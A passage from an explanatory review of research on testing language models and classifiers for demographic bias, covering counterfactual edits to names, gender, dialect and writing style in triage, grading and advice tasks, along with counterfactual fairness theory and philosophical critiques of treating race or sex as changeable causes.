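| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
| Information about the agent's past scores | 9.0% |
| Information about the customer | 9.6% |
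| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

A few culturally marked words raised the flip rate by roughly half compared with a name alone. They also changed confidence by about 10 points on average, compared with 4 points for a change of gender. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues think safety training has made LLMs cautious about obvious signs of identity, such as names, but has left a bias against subtler ones.

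That may be right, but the larger edits would probably have flipped more answers anyway. The added words could even change the correct answer. If the question is whether the agent ended the call warmly, "God bless, have a great day!" is evidence. An LLM checked every edited transcript for changes in meaning and rejected 20% of the edits for ethnicity and religion. Human reviewers then accepted 98% of the remaining edits that used linguistic cues.

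Claude Sonnet 4 checked the edits and was also one of the 18 LLMs tested. It had the lowest flip rate, 5.4%. That ranking may be accurate, but the model had already removed the edits it classified as changing the meaning, which would tend to lower its own flip rate.

To measure the audit's noise floor, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues ran unedited transcripts several times. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.3% of its answers, DeepSeek-R1 9.0% and Claude 3.5 Haiku none. Every model's flip rate after the edits was higher than its noise floor, so they conclude that the flips are a response to the edits rather than chance. The difference was small for DeepSeek-R1 (10.9% against 9.0%) and larger for Claude 3.5 Haiku (10.6% against zero). But without a paraphrase baseline, there is no way to tell how many of Haiku's flips the change in identity caused, rather than the rewording.

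The flip rate and the average size of the score change don't measure direction, so they also don't show whether women got worse ratings than men, or Muslims worse than Christians. They do show that identity was far from the strongest influence. Telling an LLM what a supervisor had previously said about the agent, such as that she needed more empathy, changed its answers more than twice as often as changing her gender did.

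### A patient's gender in emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five LLMs on emergency triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient needs care. It used 9,346 pairs of cases made from the records of about 9,300 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. The LLMs rated each case's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The edits changed the identity of the patient, who had not written the text.

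A program filled in a template with the patient's age, complaint, vital signs and medication. The edit, made without an LLM, changed only the first line, for instance from "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "DeShawn, 59-year-old male". The new name always came from the same racial group as the old one. These constraints rule out most off-target changes, such as a shift in tone.

They measured direction by dividing the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating by the number in which the man did. A ratio above 1 means that the model gave the less urgent rating to the woman more often than to the man. The last column of the table gives the difference between these two counts, calculated from the published figures.

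| Model | Flip rate | Ratio, women to men | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed | Net share of pairs with the woman less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | +4.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | +1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | +0.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | −0.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | −1.8% |

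Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender to try to reduce bias, and report that this helped with some models and made others worse. But without those details, the two versions of each case are identical, so any remaining flips must be noise. The fourth column can therefore serve as a baseline for noise.

That reading changes the main result. Young and Matthews decided in advance to count a model as sensitive to gender if its flip rate was above 5%, and all five models exceeded that threshold. Yet Mistral changed its rating slightly more often when the two texts were identical than when the gender differed. Its ratio of 0.92 is also compatible with no preference, so there is little evidence that it relied on gender.

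DeepSeek's flip rate was no higher than its noise floor either, but its flips had a clear direction. With the gender visible, the woman got the less urgent rating in about 8.2% of pairs and the man got it in 3.8%. With the details removed, the two directions were equally common. This is a real example of the problem described earlier, in which two equal flip rates hide an effect. For chest pain, DeepSeek gave the less urgent rating to the woman in 91 pairs and to the man in 10.

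The ratio can also mislead. Nemotron's 0.92 is closer to 1 (no preference) than Gemini's 1.34, but Nemotron flips so often that its net shift against men is about as large as Gemini's against women.

The fourth column is only a rough noise floor, since removing a patient's age gives the model less information and may make it less stable. That probably explains why Nemotron flipped more often without the details. A better control is to run the full text twice, which Young and Matthews did for a random 500 cases. The answer changed in two of the 499 cases that gave valid answers (0.4%). But they did this only with Gemini, by far the most stable of the five models.

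Averages over all patients can also hide differences by age. Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients under 45, 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64 and 2.13 for those over 64, so a test that used only patients under 45 would have found no bias against women.

### Was it the name or the word "female"?

The main edit changed two cues at once, so Young and Matthews tried them separately on the two models with the clearest bias against women:

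| What changed | DeepSeek flip rate | DeepSeek ratio | Gemini flip rate | Gemini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

The paper concludes that the two models have the same bias for different reasons. DeepSeek responds to the stated gender, while Gemini's bias appears only when the name and the stated gender change together.

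The conclusion about DeepSeek is fairly secure. Changing the stated gender alone produced a bit more than half of the net shift. But the name-only edit doesn't show how much a name affects ratings by signaling gender, because it replaced one woman's name with another's, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. It is in effect a one-word paraphrase baseline, and it flipped nearly as many of DeepSeek's ratings as changing the gender did. Testing the effect of a name as the only sign of gender would require deleting the word "female" and then changing Keisha to DeShawn.

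Oddly, changing one cue flipped far more of Gemini's ratings than changing both. The most likely reason is technical. Young and Matthews ran the main test through one hosting service and the separate tests through another, then compared the new ratings with the original ones. A third edit, which removed the name and gender but kept the age, flipped 18.0% of ratings. Three different edits that all flip 18% to 19% of ratings probably have a common cause, and the change of service is an obvious candidate. The 0.4% from the repeated runs doesn't rule this out, because both runs used the same service. Until somebody reruns the unedited cases on the second service, Gemini's results are weak evidence of how names and stated gender combine.

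### The same answer in a different style

A student's writing can suggest a first language, an age or a social background without stating any of them. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, changed only the style of student answers, none of which stated who the student was. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and made three versions of each answer: one with grammar mistakes, one in informal language and one imitating the phrasing of a non-native speaker.

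A mathematics answer in an informal style read "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides so 2x = 8", and one in a non-native style included "2x is becoming 8". Two LLMs, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded each response from 1 to 10. Their instructions were to judge only the content and not to deduct points for grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

The essays lost marks anyway:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
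|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six deductions were statistically significant. None was significant in programming, and only one was in mathematics, where Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing.

Each condition had only 20 essays, but the largest effect did not come from a few bad cases. Llama gave whole-number grades, so an average loss of 1.90 with the reported effect size is possible only if at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. The effect size, a Cohen's d of 4.25, is so large mainly because the deduction was so uniform.

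Jadhav and colleagues attribute the difference between subjects to how subjective the grading is. A grader can check that x = 4 however the student words it, but has to form an overall judgement of an essay. The results fit this explanation, but all the original answers were good, with human grades from 7 to 10. Grading a half-right proof also takes judgement, so an LLM might penalise slang more there.

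It is also harder to change an essay's style without changing its content. If an informal version turns "the evidence suggests" into "everyone knows", the argument is weaker, and a fair grader should notice. There are human grades for each question but not for each version, so they can't show how many points a teacher with the same instructions would have taken off. Workers provided this comparison for the restaurant reviews by rating both versions of each one. A similar comparison here would show how much of the two-point loss the rewritten essay deserved.

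### Telling the model to ignore it

The instruction to disregard style didn't prevent the deductions, but it may have reduced them. Jadhav and colleagues treat the deductions as a failure of the instruction, but they never graded the essays without it. The other two audits compared prompts with and without a similar instruction.

In the call-centre audit, adding a reminder about fairness lowered the flip rate for seven of the eight models by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points and raised it slightly for the eighth. In the triage audit, the models were told to rely only on clinical signs and not on age, gender, race or name. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of accuracy, but DeepSeek's barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12.

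An instruction to ignore gender made GPT-4.1 Nano more biased. Its flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and its ratio fell from 1.11 to 0.80. Some of the extra flips may be noise, since nobody reran identical texts with this prompt, but the ratio is clearly below 1. The net shift is about 4% of pairs, with the man rated less urgent. The model was nearly neutral before the instruction was added, and afterward it was about as biased against men as DeepSeek was against women.

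### Four ways to signal the same identity

A tester who wants to know how a model treats Black people has to choose a cue, and most studies use only one. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four. The study looked at how LLM assistants advise users, not how classifiers label texts, although two of its three tasks had yes-or-no answers. It varied the identity of the user, who is also the writer of the request.

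Tonneau and colleagues chose questions for which the user's race and gender should make no difference. The users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, whether an employer was breaking the law, or what salary to request. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts in all to three models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

One request began "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days." The *stated* cue was a note before the request saying that the user was a Black male. The *name* cue was a note saying that the user was called Tyrone. The *conversation history* cue was a real earlier exchange between an LLM and a Black man, for example about converting a Cadillac to electric power, placed before the request. For the *dialect* cue, GPT-5 nano rewrote the request itself in African American English, so that it began "I done had unexplained weight loss", and a native speaker reviewed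 the rewrites.

They also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often the models recognized a Black user:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Conversation history | under 2% | under 2% |

The ranges for names cover three different lists. OLMo 2 recognized 65.1% of the stated identities and assumed that practically everyone else was white.

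### Do the cues agree?

For each task and model, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black users by the average for white users. They then looked for contradictions, in which one cue clearly favoured Black users and another clearly favoured white users. Eight of the nine combinations of task and model had at least one contradiction. Gender cues also contradicted each other in eight of the nine.

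They also counted how often a single cue pointed in the opposite direction from the majority of cues. This happened 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations, and conversation history in five. Names rarely disagreed, partly because the majority included three lists of names that gave nearly identical results.

Most of these contradictions concern small differences. OLMo 2 had the largest dialect gaps, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks. Some cues were tested with hundreds of thousands of prompts, so a ratio of 1.01 can differ reliably from 0.99. The direction of the effect then flips, although neither effect matters much to any single user. An audit that reports only which group the model favours could still reach opposite conclusions depending on the cue.

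Tonneau and colleagues also measured how similarly the cues changed the answers from one prompt to the next. They subtracted the answer without any cue from the answer with one, and calculated the correlation between cues across prompts. These are averages over tasks and models:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of Black or white names | 0.99 |
| Name and stated identity | 0.84 |
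| Conversation history and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same cue, Black and white users | 0.98 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |

They conclude from the last two rows that how a prompt signals identity matters more than which identity it signals. A note that the user is called Tyrone changes the advice in nearly the same way as a note with a typical white name, so most of the change comes from having a note at all. This is another reason not to compare an edited text only with its original.

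Chance variation can make these correlations too high, because every change is measured from the same answers without a cue. If one of those answers happens to be "no" when it would usually be "yes", every cue will seem to push the answer towards "yes", and the cues will appear to agree. This can affect names the most, because each prompt ran with dozens of names and the noise from individual names averaged out. The comparison between Black and white users doesn't have this problem, except for dialect, where the request without a cue stands in for the white user.

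### What else a cue brings with it

Each cue changes more than identity, some much more than others. A stated label adds a few words and leaves the request unchanged. A name may also suggest class or age. A conversation history also introduces a topic, and one of the two collections was not matched by topic between the groups. If Black and white users asked about different things, topic rather than race could explain a difference in the advice, especially since the models almost never recognized the user's race from the history.

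Dialect is the only cue that changes the wording of the request itself, including its grammar, vocabulary and probably its formality. Tonneau and colleagues scored every prompt with a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length. African American English lowered the score, conversation histories raised it, and readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model. They had no matched paraphrases in Standard English, so it isn't clear how much of the dialect effect any equally large rewrite would produce.

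OLMo 2 never predicted from the dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest differences between dialect and Standard English of the three models. Its output changed with the form of the language even though, as far as anyone could measure, the model didn't connect that form to a group. A tester who used the model's prediction to check whether the cue had worked would have discarded the cue with the biggest effect.

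In a regression, the model's guess about the user seemed to matter more than the cue in the prompt. GPT-5.2 suggested salaries $1,239 higher when it had guessed that the user was Black rather than white, but only $238 higher when the prompt contained a cue for a Black user. The guess was a significant predictor in seven of the nine combinations. Tonneau and colleagues take this to mean that the answers follow what the model infers more closely than what the tester intended. But the models made most of their correct guesses when the prompt stated the user's race outright. The guess may therefore mainly indicate which kind of cue the prompt contained, and its coefficient may reflect how the models respond to an explicit label.

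### When the model can tell who wrote the essay

The same difficulty arises with real student essays. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o score 5,592 unedited essays by American school students that trained human raters had already graded. In separate sessions, GPT-4o read the same essays and guessed each student's gender and whether English was their first language.

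When GPT-4o guessed, it was right about gender 86% to 96% of the time, depending on the topic, and about first language 75% to 87% of the time. On five of the six topics, more than 92% of the students were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been right more often than GPT-4o was about first language. This comparison is rough because GPT-4o's accuracy excludes the cases where it answered "uncertain".

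GPT-4o's scores were more biased for students whose first language it had predicted correctly. On some topics, its scoring error for non-native speakers was also larger when it had classified them as non-native. These results suggest, but don't establish, that GPT-4o scores students differently because it identifies them as English learners.

The same pattern could appear even if GPT-4o doesn't use the student's first language when scoring. Suppose two students are both learning English. One writes almost like a native speaker, and GPT-4o doesn't identify her as a learner. The other drops articles and mixes up prepositions, so GPT-4o identifies him easily. Those mistakes may also act as a confounder, by leading GPT-4o to underrate a good argument or to misjudge how much a human rater would deduct for the errors.

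The small number of non-native speakers adds to the uncertainty. The whole sample included 561, of whom 374 wrote about distance learning and only 26 about the first topic. Yang, Raković and colleagues gave the rarer groups more weight in their regression, which balances the groups but can't make up for the lack of data on them.

Two edits would help separate the explanations. The first would add a line saying whether the writer is a native speaker, leaving the essay unchanged. If the score changed, GPT-4o would be relying on that information about the writer. The second would correct the essay's articles and prepositions but keep its argument. If only the second edit changed the score, GPT-4o would be responding to the writing rather than to the writer's identity.

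### A label can pass where a style fails

Passing a test with one cue is therefore weak evidence about the others. A grader may give an essay the same mark whether or not it begins "I am a woman" and still take two points off for slang. If women and men, or teenagers and adults, differ in how often they use slang, the deduction will lower one group's marks more. Conversely, DeepSeek's triage ratings changed when a single line said "male" instead of "female", and a test that varied only the wording of the symptoms would have missed this.

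When GPT-4 imitates a whole person's voice, as it did for the teenage and elderly tweeters, the test can detect a response to stated identity or to writing style but can't separate the two. Finding out why the output changed takes at least three edited versions: one that states the identity in the original style, one that adopts the style without stating the identity, and one that does both. Each version also needs a comparison paraphrase that changes the text about as much but adds neither cue. For the abusive-language classifiers that flagged more tweets written in Black-aligned language, this would mean rewriting the same tweets in Standard English and comparing the change in score with the change after an equally heavy rewrite that kept the dialect.

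Style is also harder to test than a stated identity, because many marking schemes award points for clear sentences and a suitable tone, while none award them for being a woman. Jadhav and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the graders to ignore style, so any deduction for slang alone counted as an error. Under a scheme that gives two points out of ten for academic language, the same two-point loss might be correct. A tester would then need human graders to mark both versions under that scheme, and would count as bias only the part of the model's deduction that exceeds theirs.

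## When is it wrong for a classifier to respond to who the writer is?

Suppose someone posts on a medical forum, "My chest has felt tight since this morning," and a classifier scores how urgently they need a reply. An edit changes the writer's stated age from 24 to 74, and the score rises. The classifier relies on the writer's age, which isn't a mistake because heart disease is far more common at 74.

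Now suppose a stance classifier gives the tweet "Abortion should be legal everywhere" a lower probability of support after an edit adds 50 years to the writer's age. The lower probability is a mistake, because the words express the same position whoever writes them. The edits show that both classifiers rely on age, but what the label records determines whether they should.

Many tweets are less clear, such as "Typical Supreme Court." A classifier might guess the stance behind this tweet more accurately if it used the writer's age, since older and younger people differ in their views on average. That would be defensible if the label recorded what the writer probably thinks, but not if it recorded what the tweet expresses. Anyone who wants to follow public opinion needs to know what the tweets express, since a classifier that counts farmers as opposed because they usually are won't reveal when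 they change their minds.

### Should the correct label survive the edit?

The tester should answer this question before running the classifier, so that the classifier's output can't influence the answer. One way is to have people label both versions of the text, as CEBaB's workers did with the restaurant reviews. For the chest pain example, the labellers would need to be doctors, and ideally each doctor would rate only one version.

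If the doctors rate both versions as equally urgent, any consistent shift in the classifier's score beyond the paraphrase baseline is an error. If they rate the older patient as more urgent, a classifier that ignored age would be wrong, and the tester has to compare the change in the classifier's score with the change in the doctors' ratings. For example, if the doctors' average rating rises by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the classifier's score rises by 0.5, the classifier is right to respond to age, but its response is 0.3 too large.

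Some testers leave out the cases where this problem arises. Yang, Levy and colleagues, for example, excluded diagnostic questions where the patient's gender was medically relevant. That makes the remaining flips easier to interpret, but such a test can't detect a model that gives gender too much weight when it is relevant.

Human labels can't always show whether a classifier is wrong to respond to who the writer is, because the labellers may share its bias. If doctors take chest pain less seriously in women, they will rate the same symptoms as less serious when an edit changes the writer from a man to a woman, and a classifier that copies their ratings will look correct. Records of who turned out to be ill avoid this problem, but they don't show which predictors are acceptable.

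*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) describes UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in children under two. Its seven yes-or-no inputs include the patient's age, sex and race. Few people would object to using a baby's age, but using race is more controversial, and earlier work found significant racial bias in the calculator. Race could predict infection in a hospital's records only because it correlates with something else, such as which children doctors choose to test.

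### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test that doesn't ask whether a prediction matches the label. They call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write A for the protected attribute, such as gender, X for the other observed facts about the person, and U for background factors that the model of the world leaves unexplained, such as talent or luck. The prediction Ŷ is *counterfactually fair* if

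P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The notation A←a′ means that we set A to a′ and recalculate everything that A influences. LIBERTy used the same procedure for the nurse's interview, but its creators already knew U, whereas here the tester has to infer it from X and A.

A *minimal swap* changes A and holds all of X fixed. The two tests can produce opposite results, as in an example from Kusner and colleagues. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else.

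To put numbers on this, let A be 1 for drivers of that race and 0 for others, let U be aggressiveness, and let the preference for red be X = A + U. Accidents depend only on U. If the insurer predicts them from X alone, the best formula might be 0.8X, leaving out a constant. If it also uses race, the best formula is X − A, which equals U exactly. These are the predictions for a driver with U = 1:

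| Formula | Actual driver (A = 1, X = 2) | Only race changes (A = 0, X = 2) | Race and car preference change (A = 0, X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8X | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| X − A | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The formula that leaves out race passes the minimal swap, but under it this driver pays more than they would have if they had been of another race. The formula that includes race is counterfactually fair because it subtracts the part of the car preference that comes from race, even though it fails the minimal swap.

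Slang could play the same role in an abusive-language classifier as the red car. If angry people and young people both use more slang, a fair classifier might have to give slang less weight when the writer is young. A tester who changed only "I'm 17" to "I'm 71" would find that the classifier relies on age, and might wrongly report this as a bias.

Making a model counterfactually fair usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of American law students. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used all the data and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The second model's predictions still changed when the researchers changed a student's race and recalculated the test scores. Two counterfactually fair models had typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929.

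Accuracy and fairness conflict even more directly in LIBERTy's nurse interviews, where men face more violence under the equations used to generate the data. A classifier that predicted every label correctly would not be counterfactually fair, because its predictions would depend on gender. This dependence seems harmless if a hospital uses the predictions to offer protection, since ignoring gender would leave some men without help. But if a manager used them to avoid hiring nurses at risk, it would keep some men from getting jobs. Kusner and colleagues leave the choice of protected attributes to the user, so a tester could treat gender as protected for hiring but not for offering help.

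### A CV with no direct effect

Suppose a classifier scores CVs, and an edit changes the gender of the applicant, who is also the writer. Gender has no influence on the score except through education and experience. (In LIBERTy's CVs, it acts through education alone.) Let G be 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and let u and v stand for everything else that shapes a career:

education = 3 + G + u years

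experience = 6 + 2G + v years

score = 5 × education + 2 × experience

Tom has four years of education after school and ten years of experience, so u is 0 and v is 2. The employer interviews anyone who scores at least 35.

| Version | Education | Experience | Score | Interview? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's CV | 4 | 10 | 40 | yes |
| Only gender changes | 4 | 10 | 40 | yes |
| Gender and experience change | 4 | 8 | 36 | yes |
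| Gender, education and experience change | 3 | 8 | 31 | no |

The direct effect is zero, because the score doesn't use gender. The total effect is −9, of which −5 comes through education and −4 through experience. This classifier would therefore pass the minimal swap test but violate counterfactual fairness.

The employer could reply that experience makes people better at the job. A woman who has less experience because earlier employers turned her down could answer that the classifier penalizes her for their discrimination. Both statements can be true. In this example, any classifier that rewards education and experience without adjusting for gender will show a total effect, so the −9 reflects unequal careers as much as anything peculiar to this classifier.

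Kusner and colleagues also offer a version for people who accept some influences of gender but not others. The tester lists the unfair paths from the attribute to the outcome, lets those change, and holds everything on the remaining paths at its actual value. If education is a fair consideration but the gap in experience is not, the tester compares 40 with 36. Tom would have got the interview either way, but a man who scored 38 would have lost his interview.

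The mathematics doesn't determine which paths are unfair. Kusner and colleagues give an example in which women face more rejections because they apply more often to competitive university courses, and judge this acceptable if applicants control their choice of course. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from certain subjects would call the same path unfair.

### Deciding what else would have changed

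The CV example came with equations that we don't have for real careers. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a fairness test depends on such equations. In its example, a tax authority predicts fraud from income, and being local instead of an immigrant raises income by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A local man with an income of 0.9 would have had 0.7 as an immigrant, so the classifier has to make the same prediction for both incomes. If nationality had no influence on income, his income would be 0.9 in both cases and there would be no difference to test.

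They also trained three classifiers on invented data without the protected attribute, so a minimal swap could never change a prediction. They then had an algorithm infer the causal graph under different assumptions. The share of predictions that changed in the counterfactuals rose as they specified more of the causal order, and fell when they ruled out any influence of the attribute on one of the two features. In one such case, the confidence interval was also narrow, so a precise result can still depend on an untested assumption.

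A tester could let an LLM decide what else should change. Anderson and colleagues did this with tables of data rather than text, changing the race of UTICalc's patients and criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset. They made one set of counterfactuals by flipping only race, and another by asking Llama 3 8B to flip race and then alter any other facts that race would plausibly have influenced.

Anderson and colleagues discarded about 32% of the LLM's UTICalc records and 23% of its COMPAS records because these broke causal relationships that an algorithm had learned from the data. The algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden confounders, so this filter may have removed some valid records and kept some invalid ones.

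The prompt also told the LLM to avoid stereotypical effects, which is hard. Suppose the LLM changes a defendant from Black to white and has to decide whether to lower the number of earlier offences on record. Kusner and colleagues describe how heavier policing of some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there even if people there don't break the law more often. That would be a reason to lower the number, but a stereotype about race and crime would lead to the same edit.

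Anderson and colleagues used both sets to reduce a model's racial bias by adjusting its internal calculations. Adjustments based on the simple flips usually reduced the measured effect of race more (by 0.09 to 0.15, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 for those based on the LLM's records). But they also lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points, compared with at most 2 for the LLM's records. On COMPAS, one flip-based adjustment instead increased the effect of race by 0.165. Anderson and colleagues suspect that flipping race alone creates unrealistic records.

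That may be right, but the two sets also differed in size and filtering. The experiment compares ways to correct a model, so it doesn't show whether an audit's result would depend on which set was used. The two sets also measure different quantities. When only race changes, the difference in output is a direct effect, although Anderson and colleagues call both results a total effect.

### Can sex or race change on its own?

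All of these tests assume that sex or race is one fact about a person, which influences other facts such as education. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this assumption for race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) extend the argument to sex in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*

They begin with religion. Catholics go to Sunday Mass and believe in the resurrection of Christ. These practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. Philosophers say that they *constitute* it, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule without causing it. In a causal diagram with an arrow from "Catholic" to each, they would instead be separate effects. The diagram would imply that we could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple for all Catholics and leave the religion otherwise the same.

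Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex works in a similar way. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women, but the gap vanished within departments. The standard causal analysis treats department choice as an effect of sex and tests for discrimination in whatever effect remains. In their view, the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, so an analysis that holds department choice fixed removes part of what it is meant to study.

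Their main argument for this compares sex with earlobes. Someone who rejected applicants with attached earlobes would be behaving irrationally, but we wouldn't call for special laws against it. Sex discrimination is a more serious wrong because sex already affects how people live and how others treat them. If we set all that aside to isolate the direct effect of sex, sex becomes much like earlobe shape, and we lose the reason for treating its direct effect as especially unfair.

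Kohler-Hausmann adds that the same credentials can mean different things for different applicants. An employer may value a high school diploma differently for a Black and a white applicant because American schools are segregated and unequal. A man and a woman who apply for a job with identical CVs and wear identical skirts differ in more than sex, because a skirt means something different on a man. Changing the gender of a married writer in the forum posts discussed earlier raises a similar problem.

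Courts face a similar problem. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses an employer who fires a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept her job, which suggests discrimination by sex, but a woman married to a woman would also have been fired, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. Both counterfactuals are true, and no other fact about the employee shows which one matters.

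The edits are still possible. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that you can tell a decision-maker that a Catholic applicant never attends Mass and observe what happens. Kohler-Hausmann also calls audit studies valuable, but gives a different explanation of why they are convincing. When employers reject Black applicants with the same credentials as white ones, we recognize discrimination because we already believe that people with those credentials deserve the same treatment. The objection is therefore much stronger against using "the direct effect of gender" to define unfairness than against reporting that a classifier scored two texts differently.

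### What the replies leave of the test

One reply is to study perceptions instead of traits, as Greiner and Rubin (2011) suggest in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. The tester asks what would have happened if the decision-maker had believed the person belonged to another group. This suits classifiers well because they receive only the text. The approach preserves the minimal swap but not the total effect because, as Weinberger points out, an employer's perception of an applicant's race cannot explain the qualifications the applicant already has.

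Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose treating race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can change. A study can expose people to a racial cue, or it can compare members of the same group who differ in one element, such as skin tone. In their lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) advise choosing an element that is both changeable and relevant to the question. They give surnames as an example: about 90% of Americans called Washington are Black, and 98% of those called Yoder are white.

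This leaves a set of narrower tests, which report the effect of a surname, a dialect or a neighbourhood instead of "the effect of race". That fits the finding of Tonneau and colleagues that different cues for the same group often had opposite effects. But the separate results may not add up to an effect of race. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the metaphor of race as a bundle of sticks suggests the bundle would work the same way after somebody changed one stick. If race has its meaning and effects because of its parts and how they fit together, changing one part may change the whole.

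Weinberger instead objects that a name isn't part of race. Researchers change the name because it signals race, and their choice of names only makes sense if that is its purpose. In one experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs with typically Black or white names. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among Black Americans, because people in a survey didn't associate those names with Black men.

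Weinberger therefore describes such experiments as *signal manipulations*. The tester changes the signal to what it would have been if the person had belonged to the other group, and keeps the person's qualifications the same. This can be done even if race is a social status that no experiment can change. His example is Kohler-Hausmann's imaginary society, in which commoners step off the pavement for royals, who wear purple capes. A tester can find out whether people treat royals differently by giving a commoner a cape, even though the cape doesn't make her royal. The result doesn't show whether the custom is wrong.

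This reply barely weakens the test, provided that the signal conveys the writer's identity and little else. Leavitt (2024), in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*, warns that a racial cue can also lead people to infer other attributes, which existing experiments may not be able to separate from race. It is also doubtful that language models pick up the signal, since those that Tonneau and colleagues tested usually failed to recognize Black users by their names.

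Dialect is the hardest case for Weinberger's account. OLMo 2 gave different advice when a request was in African American English, although it never identified the writer as Black from the dialect. If a model responds to race only when a signal reveals the writer's group to it, then OLMo 2 wasn't responding to race, and its developers could say that it reacts only to grammar. But if a group's way of speaking is part of what makes it that group, a model that gives worse advice in that dialect is treating Black users worse, whether or not it can identify them.
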